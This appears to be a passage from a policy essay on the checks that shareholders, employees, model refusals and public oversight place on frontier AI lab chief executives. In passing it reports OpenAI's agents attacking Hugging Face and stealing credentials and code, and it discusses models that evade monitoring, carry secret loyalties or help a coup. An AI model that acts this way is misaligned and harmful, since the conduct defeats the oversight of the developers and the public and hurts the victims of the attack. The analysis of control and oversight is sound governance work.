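Shareholders can sue to enforce a Delaware public benefit corporation's duties only if they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth at a listed company if that is less. Of the two labs with this legal form, Anthropic is listed, so its threshold is $2 million. OpenAI was still private in early December 2026, so its threshold was 2 per cent, or $25 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Only a few very large holders, such as Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, could sue on their own, though smaller ones could combine their shares.

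A low threshold makes it easier to bring a case, but winning one is still hard because the law gives directors wide discretion. The duty also covers stockholders' financial interests, so an investor could use the same law to complain that a board had given up too much profit for safety.

SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Texas lets listed companies set a much higher barrier to derivative lawsuits, in which shareholders sue directors or officers on the company's behalf. SpaceX chose the maximum, which requires those suing to hold 3 per cent of its stock, the same $53 billion. Because directors are presumed to have acted properly, shareholders must also show fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. According to Mondaq, a federal court has already upheld a 3 per cent threshold at Southwest Airlines and dismissed the case of a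 shareholder who owned too little stock.

SpaceX's rules also forbid class actions, in which many investors sue together over losses too small to justify separate cases. Shareholders must take disputes to a Texas business court, and claims that court cannot hear, including the most important kind of securities fraud, go to private arbitration, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*. These rules may not last. Lawyers told Law360 that shareholders would certainly challenge them and that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

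The limits on lawsuits could soon matter for deals between Musk's own companies. In October 2026 SpaceX and Tesla, the car maker he also runs, each set up a special committee of directors, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. SpaceX's committee is considering a merger of the two. The pension funds had asked SpaceX to let shareholders unconnected with Musk vote separately on such deals. Without that vote, a lawsuit might be those shareholders' best protection against a bad price, but few of them own the $53 billion of stock needed to bring one.

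Lawsuits help most when a chief executive has lied to investors or taken something from the company. Benchmark's threat to sue Kalanick for fraud gave it bargaining power, and a lab's chief executive who misled investors about safety tests could face a similar claim. But a company can protect itself by disclosing the danger in advance. Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic's filing warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who bought shares after reading that warning would struggle to argue that the company had hidden those risks.

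### How often boards dismiss chief executives

Economists have studied dismissals of chief executives at large US companies for decades, mostly by asking how boards respond to poor financial results. Lucian Taylor's *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010) examines why boards dismiss only about 2 per cent of chief executives a year. In its model, directors do not know how able a new chief executive is. They learn a little from each year's profits and dismiss the chief executive when their estimate of that ability falls low enough to justify the cost of a replacement.

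Taylor then asked how high that cost must be to explain so few dismissals. He found that the average board behaves as if replacing its chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million. Most of this reflects entrenchment, meaning the directors' reluctance to act against someone they work with or depend on, rather than real costs to the company such as severance pay or a search for a successor. In his model, shareholders' wealth would rise by about 3 per cent if this reluctance disappeared.

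Directors and investors appear to remove far more chief executives than official dismissals suggest, because many who "retire" have been forced out. In *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen (2021) estimated how many chief executives would have left even if their companies had done well, and attributed the remaining departures to poor performance, however they were officially described. If 12 per cent leave in a typical year, for example, and 6 per cent would have left after good results, poor performance explains half the departures. In their data, it explained between 38 and 55 per cent.

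Investors can also improve a company by replacing its founder. Start-ups that replace founders tend to do worse than others, but that may be because struggling companies are more likely to do so. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Michael Ewens and Matt Marx (2018) accounted for this by using changes in state non-compete laws, which affect how easily a start-up can hire an outside executive. They found that replacing a founder improved performance on average. Extra votes that make a founder harder to replace can therefore harm even investors.

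All this research measures restraint by financial results, so it is poor evidence about safety. A chief executive who rushes out a dangerous but popular model may have excellent results until a disaster, and directors who judge by profits would become more confident in that person every year. Jenter and Lewellen's findings are therefore much more reassuring for shareholders whose chief executive is failing financially than for anyone worried about one who is succeeding.

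### What the returns on multi-class shares show

Founders have become better at keeping their votes when their companies go public. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41 per cent of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with an average of about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in 2025, 15 had more than one class.

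Ritter found that shares in technology companies with multi-class stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while shares in those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Defenders of founder control can fairly cite this as evidence that it does not usually ruin shareholders.

The extra votes may not have caused the higher returns. Founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping control because investors are eager to buy, so these companies might have done just as well with equal votes. Returns also depend on the price investors paid. Investors who paid less for shares because they expected the founder to waste money would earn a good return if the founder wasted slightly less than they feared.

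Even a perfect estimate of the effect on returns would be weak evidence about whether anyone could restrain the founder. Harm to people outside the company lowers its returns only if the company has to pay for it, and three years is a short time in which to observe a rare disaster. These figures also can't distinguish a founder who has never needed restraining from one whom nobody could have restrained.

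### When money is plentiful

Cash was decisive at WeWork partly because Neumann had nowhere else to get it. Refusing to invest gives an investor much less influence over a chief executive when others are willing to invest. Suppose a lab needs $30 billion and ten investors are each willing to provide $5 billion. Four of them could refuse because they distrust the chief executive, and the lab could still raise the full amount from the other six. If only seven investors were interested, two refusals would leave it $5 billion short.

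The history of start-ups supports this. In *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs*, Michael Ewens and Joan Farre-Mensa (2020) studied a 1996 US law that made it easier for private companies to raise money. They concluded that the increased supply of capital gave founders more bargaining power over investors, and that founders used this power to keep their companies private for longer. The chief executive of a private company also avoids much of the disclosure that a listed company owes its shareholders.

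Alphabet has been in the strongest position because it could pay for AI out of its own earnings. Its operations brought in $164.7 billion in 2025, more than the $91.4 billion it spent on data centres and other capital projects, so its investors could not have stopped that work by withholding new money. They may gain some influence if spending grows faster than earnings and Alphabet has to borrow or sell more shares.

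OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed to investor pressure because they depend on outsiders for enormous sums. SoftBank's conditions in 2025 helped push OpenAI to restructure, and weaker demand for OpenAI's shares late in 2026 gave the remaining investors more leverage. But what investors ask for matters as much as their power to get it. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted from the published contract. A chief executive who delayed a model for safety could miss such a target and lose the money.

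Some of these investors also supply the labs with computing power. Broadcom, which makes chips, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of cash rent for its equipment. The debt normally carries 9 per cent interest, which rises to 13 per cent during a "Breach Period". As a creditor, Broadcom has reason to worry if Anthropic is badly run. But suppliers also earn more when a lab trains and sells more models, so they would lose a customer as well as an investment if they cut off a reckless but fast-growing lab.

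## Whether employees can restrain a chief executive

Employees know how to build a lab's models, and that knowledge is harder to replace than money or chips. They can resign and take it to a rival, or stay and tell outsiders what managers are doing. Since 2018, staff at Google and OpenAI have won several policy changes this way, most of them over a single contract or rule. But employees have decided who would run a frontier lab only once, at OpenAI in 2023, when they brought the chief executive back.

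### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

Google had an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to help the military interpret drone footage. In April 2018 employees petitioned Google to cancel the contract immediately and adopt a policy against future military work. Nearly 4,000 people signed (Gizmodo, 2018), under 5 per cent of the roughly 85,000 who worked for Google and its parent company. Close to a dozen resigned, according to Silicon Republic's *Google staff resign in protest of continuing military collaboration*.

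Google's leaders resisted at first, but on 1 June they told staff they would not renew the contract. The Intercept (2018) reports that work would continue until the contract ran out in March 2019, and that Google had not ruled out other military contracts involving AI. The petitioners therefore got neither an immediate cancellation nor a ban on military work. A few days later, though, Google published principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

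Google removed the pledge from its website in February 2025, less than seven years after making it (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Employees had won a public statement that managers could withdraw without asking anybody.

Maven is still the best evidence that staff can reverse a decision their managers wanted to keep. But reversing it cost Google fairly little. The contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, although managers hoped for much more, and Google had plenty of other customers. A chief executive would lose far more by giving up the release of a leading model.

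### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

OpenAI's staff won a concession in May 2024 without an organised campaign. Vox reported that people leaving the company had to promise never to criticise it, and to keep the promise secret, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result.

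Within days of the report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to their shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over those shares. The concession seems to have lasted, since three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 publicly criticised the company within days.

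The agreements had worked only while they were secret. One person's refusal and one news report were enough to undo them, because OpenAI could hardly defend them to the people it was trying to recruit. The episode is therefore a poor guide to disputes in which a chief executive has a reasonable case.

Current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on 4 June 2024, while the fallout was continuing, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI #8*. Of its 13 signatories, 11 were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The signatories argued that labs have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024), and that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from making up for the lack of oversight.

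The signatories asked every frontier lab to make four commitments. Each lab would agree not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the lab over risks. It would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It would support a culture of open criticism, as long as employees protected trade secrets. It would also not retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks to the public after other channels had failed.

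OpenAI had already conceded much of the first demand. California later required the largest labs to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, which meets part of the second. The fourth has made the least progress, because it would let an employee decide that the proper channels had failed and then publish company secrets. A lab has reasonable grounds to resist that, but without it an employee has little leverage left if the board ignores a warning.

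Platformer criticised the signatories for giving few details of the recklessness they alleged. That is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence against OpenAI, but people who say confidentiality agreements silence them can hardly be expected to give many.

### Military contracts in 2026

In 2026 Google's employees tried to repeat what they had done over Maven. The company was agreeing to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". When news of the deal leaked, nearly 600 employees signed a letter against it, and the total later reached about 1,000. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military.

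Nolan's article gives several reasons why the second campaign had less effect. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, told the reporter (who shares her surname) that layoffs had weakened employees' position and that after 2018 Google closed many of the internal mailing lists that staff had used to organise. A researcher at Google DeepMind said many colleagues did not know about the deal. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, while the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing them. The second campaign also gathered a quarter as many signatures as the Maven campaign, though Google had roughly doubled in size.

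OpenAI's employees had somewhat more success. OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal soon after publicly supporting the limits Anthropic wanted on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Staff objected, at least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to guarantee some protection against mass domestic surveillance.

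It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI's staff achieved, because customers were leaving at the same time. OpenAI also kept the contract. As at Google in 2018, employees had more influence over the terms of their company's military work than over whether it did that work.

The largest staff campaign of the year appealed to the US government and made no demand of the labs' chief executives. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier labs signed a statement asking for a way to slow AI down if necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The total later reached 1,171. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signatories ask the government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They explain that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

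Amodei signed the statement, as did several other Anthropic founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed it, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), so the campaign did not test whether staff at those labs could restrain an unwilling chief executive. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg attacked the thinking behind the statement on the day it appeared, while the company's chief scientist signed it. Signing took some independence, but it did not commit Meta to anything.

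### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the attack. Wang managed safety programmes.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It did not publish the details, but told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

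The three researchers describe different cases. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had access to an executive's email. She says the company gave her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She also says she reported herself within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. He says he removed sensitive details from what he shared, and he believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

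Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They denied being the source of a press leak about model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said the internal rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still being written while they worked on it, and that conduct that was normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for dismissal. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, to avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

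A different explanation emerged later in the month. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found that disappearing messages were switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

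Disappearing messages are weak evidence of misconduct, because people also use them for ordinary privacy. But they make it harder for either side to prove what the chats contained.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, and wanted answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). By then OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and the lawmakers wanted the pause to continue until independent oversight was in place.

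They also wrote, citing *The New York Times*, that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If so, employees had the right information early enough, and executives ignored it. OpenAI did not mention the warning when it answered Casar's previous letter in August.

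The two accounts of the dismissals may both be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI had seldom enforced, and the company may have enforced it against people whose outside contacts were becoming awkward. OpenAI also had reason to worry about security, because police had arrested another of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. An investigator independent of OpenAI's management could check what the rules were in September and how the company had treated other staff who broke them.

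Even if OpenAI was entirely right, its handling of the case would make a cautious employee say less to METR. The three warned that colleagues had become afraid to speak. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had not abandoned its safety commitment. But a company can keep an agreement with an outside evaluator and still get much less from it if staff answer only the questions they are asked.

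### What gives employees leverage

Managers listen to employees they cannot easily replace. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and those who do also know which experiments have failed, so a lab that loses them may repeat expensive mistakes. Google could have replaced most of the employees who petitioned against Project Maven individually, but it was competing hard for AI researchers and did not want a reputation for building weapons.

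Job offers from other companies make employees' threats to resign credible, as Microsoft's offer to OpenAI employees did in 2023. They are most effective when another lab already has the policy the employees want. A Google researcher who objects to military work could apply to Anthropic, but Anthropic cannot hire everyone who objects. If every lab has the same policy, employees who resign lose their income and change little.

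Unvested shares, which an employee loses by leaving too soon, make resigning expensive. If a researcher has been promised $8 million in shares over four years and leaves after one, she gives up $6 million. A rival can remove this cost by matching the $6 million, which is partly why commercial rivals are more useful to a protester than nonprofits or universities. She keeps the shares she already owns, but publicly accusing her lab of recklessness could lower their price just before she can sell them.

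Agreement among staff may be the hardest thing to secure when employees try to restrain a chief executive. In 2023, most OpenAI employees could support the simple demand that Altman return, even if they disagreed about why. A demand to delay a model divides employees who think the model is dangerous from those who think a rival's would be worse. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for a way to slow every lab together, which avoids that disagreement but leaves employees dependent on governments.

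Secrecy makes agreement among staff harder still. Labs divide up sensitive work to protect it from spies, so staff may not hear about a contract or an experiment they would object to. This precaution is sensible, and the researchers who want their lab to keep its methods safe from other governments often also want to know what it is doing. But the few employees who know about a dangerous project may be unable to tell the colleagues whose support they would need.

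A lab loses little by firing a few critics, and each critic has to weigh the risk to their career against a small chance of changing the company. Legal protection is meant to make that risk more worth taking.

### Whistleblower law

California's SB 53, a frontier AI transparency law that took effect in January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier lab may not retaliate against these employees, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has broken the law's transparency rules.

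The law protects employees who report a problem to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company who have authority over them or can investigate it. Labs with annual revenue above $500 million must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give whoever files a report monthly updates on the investigation, and pass reports to officers and directors at least quarterly. A report is not passed to any director or officer accused in it of wrongdoing.

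If that last rule works as intended, a safety researcher can take a concern about Altman or Amodei to the board without telling him. In 2023, OpenAI's outside directors had to rely on screenshots and private conversations. A channel like this might have given them better evidence sooner.

Under the law, if an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. She does not have to prove that the company's stated reason is false. Employees who win can recover their legal fees.

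SB 53's whistleblower protection has large gaps. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or to outside researchers, such as those at METR and Redwood Research, so it would not have protected the conversations at issue in the October dismissals, even if they had concerned a catastrophic risk. It also does not cover most engineers, who have only California's older, more general protection for reporting suspected lawbreaking.

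Its definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. A single incident must risk causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. If a chief executive carefully directed a model to help him gain political power, his conduct might meet none of these conditions. An employee might still be able to report that he had broken the lab's published rules on internal use, or misled the public about catastrophic risks.

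In May 2025 a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report security flaws or serious dangers to regulators or Congress. A worker could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court, where remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. Employers could not force these disputes into private arbitration.

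Casar and his colleagues were still asking Altman for a voluntary promise in October 2026, which suggests that employees had no such federal law. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Better law would make a board or regulator more likely to hear about a problem. Reinstatement is less useful, because a researcher who returns by court order after two years is too late to influence the decision she objected to, and her manager can quietly stop inviting her to meetings.

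### Needing fewer people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could make employees' objections hardly matter. They observe that anyone seizing power has always needed other people. Soldiers, officials and staff can refuse to help, and a leader who expects refusals may never try. AI that could do these people's work would remove that obstacle.

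Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers. Leaders could replace staff, who might refuse orders, with AI systems that are openly loyal to them and would not refuse. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to later models it helps build, including some that the government or army uses. And a small group could keep for itself the systems that are best at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. A lab's chief executive is well placed to do all three, though Davidson and his co-authors also worry about heads of state.

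The argument depends on how completely AI can replace people. An attempted coup would still need physical force, from soldiers or robots that somebody has to build and maintain, and it would face governments and rival labs with AI of their own. While the leader still needs human engineers to create the loyal systems, employees can refuse or report the plan if they recognise it.

Automation reduces the number of employees who know about a secret plan, as well as the number needed to carry it out. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. If only five know, it falls to about 23 per cent. Employees take cues from one another, so the chances would not be independent in practice, but a plan that needs fewer people is still easier to hide.

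The effect on a walkout is just as large. If people do a share *h* of a lab's research and a share *w* of the researchers leave, the lab loses a fraction *h* × *w* of its research. This assumes that those who leave are typical and that the AI systems' output doesn't change. The table applies this to a hypothetical project that would take 12 months without a walkout.

| Researchers who leave | If people do 90% of the research | If people do 20% of the research |
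|---|---|---|
| 30% | Loses 27%; project takes 16.4 months | Loses 6%; project takes 12.8 months |
| 95% | Loses 85.5%; project takes 83 months | Loses 19%; project takes 14.8 months |

A nearly unanimous walkout at the more automated lab does less damage than a 30 per cent walkout at the other. The more automated lab could also make up for lost staff more easily. If 30 per cent of its researchers left, its AI systems would need to do 7.5 per cent more work, which the lab might manage by buying computing time. After the same walkout, the other lab's AI systems would need to do nearly four times as much work as they do now.

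These figures assume that AI systems can work without the people who left. If everything an AI system produces is useless until a researcher has checked it, losing 30 per cent of researchers could slow the lab by as much as 30 per cent, even if they did only a small share of the work. At that rate, the project would take about 17 months in either lab. So employees' leverage depends more on whether the lab can do without their work than on how much of the work they do.

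AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research, but people still choose many of the experiments and judge the results. *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories are close to the work, says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", which implies that they had not automated it by July 2026. The labs are probably between the table's two columns and moving toward the right-hand one.

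Employees may lose leverage before AI can replace them. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said that automation was reducing headcounts and had already made it harder to mount the kind of protest that ended Google's part in Maven. A manager who expects to need half as many engineers in two years has less reason to give in to them today, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

Staff who want lasting limits on a chief executive would therefore do better to ask for them soon, and in a form that does not depend on their future bargaining power. A charter amendment or an outside auditor's right of access would hold up much better under automation than a statement of principles.

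### Models that refuse

If AI takes over the work of people who might have refused orders, one remedy is to build AI that refuses too. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that labs train their models not to help with coups, even when a lab's own leaders give the orders.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should behave. It notes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed the cooperation of many people, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse as a soldier or an official might. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is among the few things Claude must never do, even if Anthropic asks. In less extreme cases Claude has to judge legitimacy, for example by considering whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains accountable to courts and voters, and is acting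 openly.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its equivalent of Anthropic's constitution, was less direct in its 2025 versions. It stated that humanity should control how AI is used, and that OpenAI would not allow its models to be used to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. It also set some rules that neither users nor companies building on OpenAI's models could override. A coup would clearly violate these principles, but the Spec did not describe a chief executive's own orders as a danger, as the constitution does.

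A model that reliably refused to help the chief executive evade the board could be a better check than most employees. It has no unvested shares to lose or mortgage to pay, and a manager cannot publicly fire it. In an automated lab, it would also be involved in every task. Such a lab would be safer than one whose models did whatever the chief executive asked.

A model may not recognise what it is helping with, because a chief executive can divide a plan into ordinary jobs, such as finding flaws in software, summarising an official's correspondence and drafting a contract. Human conspirators divide work for the same reason, but their employees talk to each other. Copies of a model see only what they are given, unless the lab has built a way for them to share information, which would create its own dangers.

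Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If a particular wording persuades one copy that a request is legitimate, it will probably persuade the others. A group of 500 employees, by contrast, will usually include a few unusually stubborn people, and one of them can be enough to expose a plan.

A model that only refuses an improper order also does less than a good employee would, since a researcher who refuses can then go to a director or the attorney general. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to rule out, for now, reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because Claude's judgment is not yet good enough and a mistaken accusation could do serious harm. That is reasonable, but it leaves a chief executive free to try again with different wording or a different model. Labs could reduce this problem by automatically sending records of serious refusals to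 directors or trustees.

Outsiders would need to check that a model refuses in real use, and not only when it recognises that it is being tested. One of the best ways is to read the model's written reasoning, but Korbak and his colleagues, who worked on this problem at OpenAI, warn that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A secret loyalty would be hardest to find in a model whose reasoning people cannot read.

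### Who can change a model's rules

OpenAI and Anthropic each write the rules for their own models and can change them, as OpenAI has repeatedly done with its Model Spec. Labs can also train versions of a model without the usual refusals, and they do so for research and testing. Anthropic's constitution covers its main, generally available models but not some specialised ones. A chief executive who wanted a cooperative system would therefore look first for an internal version trained without those refusals.

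Anthropic's constitution gives the final say over Claude's training to the company's official decision-making processes, and does not treat an individual who bypasses them as speaking for Anthropic. If Amodei secretly tried to retrain Claude to serve him, Claude would have grounds to stop helping, but even then it is not supposed to deceive its overseers or resist retraining. This limit is meant to let humans correct a model whose values have turned out badly, because a model that could block harmful changes could also block necessary ones.

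So the protection depends on who controls the official processes. A chief executive who controls them can have the rule officially changed and then use the obedient model. If a change needs the agreement of directors he did not choose, he would have to persuade or deceive them. Anthropic says it has internal mechanisms to stop its own official channels from training Claude in harmful ways, but the constitution does not give anyone outside the company a veto. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee might be able to object to a dangerous change in the Model Spec, depending on whether the change counts as a safety decision.

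Governments can ask for changes as well. Bullock reads Google's Pentagon contract as requiring Google to remove any model safeguard that prevents the government from doing something lawful. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called its terms "shameful". Even if Google must switch off a model's refusals at the government's request, those refusals could still restrain Pichai, but they would do little to restrain a president, who also has some influence over what counts as lawful.

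Davidson and his co-authors want labs to protect the rules from insiders through outside audits for secret loyalties and controls that stop any one person from altering a model alone. A lab could require three people from different departments to approve any change to what its models refuse, keep a permanent record of each change, and let an outside auditor test the version staff use internally. Each step gives somebody a chance to notice an improper change, but it also slows down routine corrections.

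People still have to carry out such a retraining, and any of them could refuse or report it. Once AI systems do that work too, a chief executive would ask the current model to train the next one not to object, and the current model could refuse only if it recognised the purpose of the request.

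## Whether public oversight does better

The main advantage of public oversight is independence. A chief executive can fire a researcher and order the retraining of a model, but has no such power over a judge or a state attorney general. This independence is much greater when officials supervise a private lab than when the government runs the project, because a president would appoint the project's head and could dismiss many of the officials whose job was to watch it. The two arrangements can therefore perform very differently on the same four tests: timely information, the power to stop, independence and staying power.

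### State disclosure laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest labs to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

SB 53 gives a lab 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. OpenAI took a week to notice its own models' attack on Hugging Face. If a lab took that long to notice an attack and then reported it on the last permitted day, it would inform California about three weeks after the attack and New York about ten days after. That would be too late for officials to stop the attack, but they might have time to ask about the next evaluation.

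It is doubtful whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Most of the law's definition of a critical incident requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, but OpenAI's agents stole credentials and code. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the attack qualified.

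The law does cover some of what happens before release. The largest labs must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But the labs' own employees write those assessments, and a chief executive secretly using a model for private ends would be unlikely to commission one.

A violation can cost a lab up to $1 million in California. In New York the limit will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A model that earns $100 million a day would earn back $1 million in under 15 minutes. The laws have more effect than the fines alone, because an attorney general might allege many violations at once and a lab that is selling shares would not want to explain a safety lawsuit to investors. The fines are still small for companies of this size.

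Neither law lets an official halt a release. New York's legislature first voted to ban labs from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to in December 2025 dropped the ban. A chief executive can also weaken the lab's plan and then follow the weaker one. SB 53 only requires the lab to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

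These laws are therefore most useful against a chief executive who conceals risks or breaks the lab's published rules, and do little about one who openly takes a risk. They could also face federal lawsuits, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Attorneys general and judges

State attorneys general have done more than disclosure laws to change how a lab governs itself. In 2025, they helped keep OpenAI under its nonprofit's control. But much of their influence came from charity law, and no charity controls Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Against those labs, an attorney general would have to rely on more ordinary powers, such as suing over misleading statements.

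Judges can order a company to stop, within days in an emergency. But somebody with the right to sue has to bring the case, with evidence that the company is breaking the law or is about to. A judge can't stop a reckless release that is legal. If a chief executive is misusing a model in secret, nobody will sue until an employee or an auditor finds out. Courts therefore depend on other people for information even more than boards do.

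### The White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary.

The accord gave no dates, so in December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have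 no deadline for finishing their work.

An outside auditor who can see raw test results could give a board much better information. But each lab will choose its own auditor, and could presumably choose a different one next year. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of these commitments as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The commitments don't let an auditor or an official delay a release.

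The accord has no legal force, but the White House is considering whether to give it some, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. For now, apart from protecting their reputations, the companies' main reason to keep their promises may be fear of the president, who earlier in the year acted against a lab that displeased him.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Among other restrictions, the company's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons can kill without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

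The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. On 24 February 2026 he met Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, who called the concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department.

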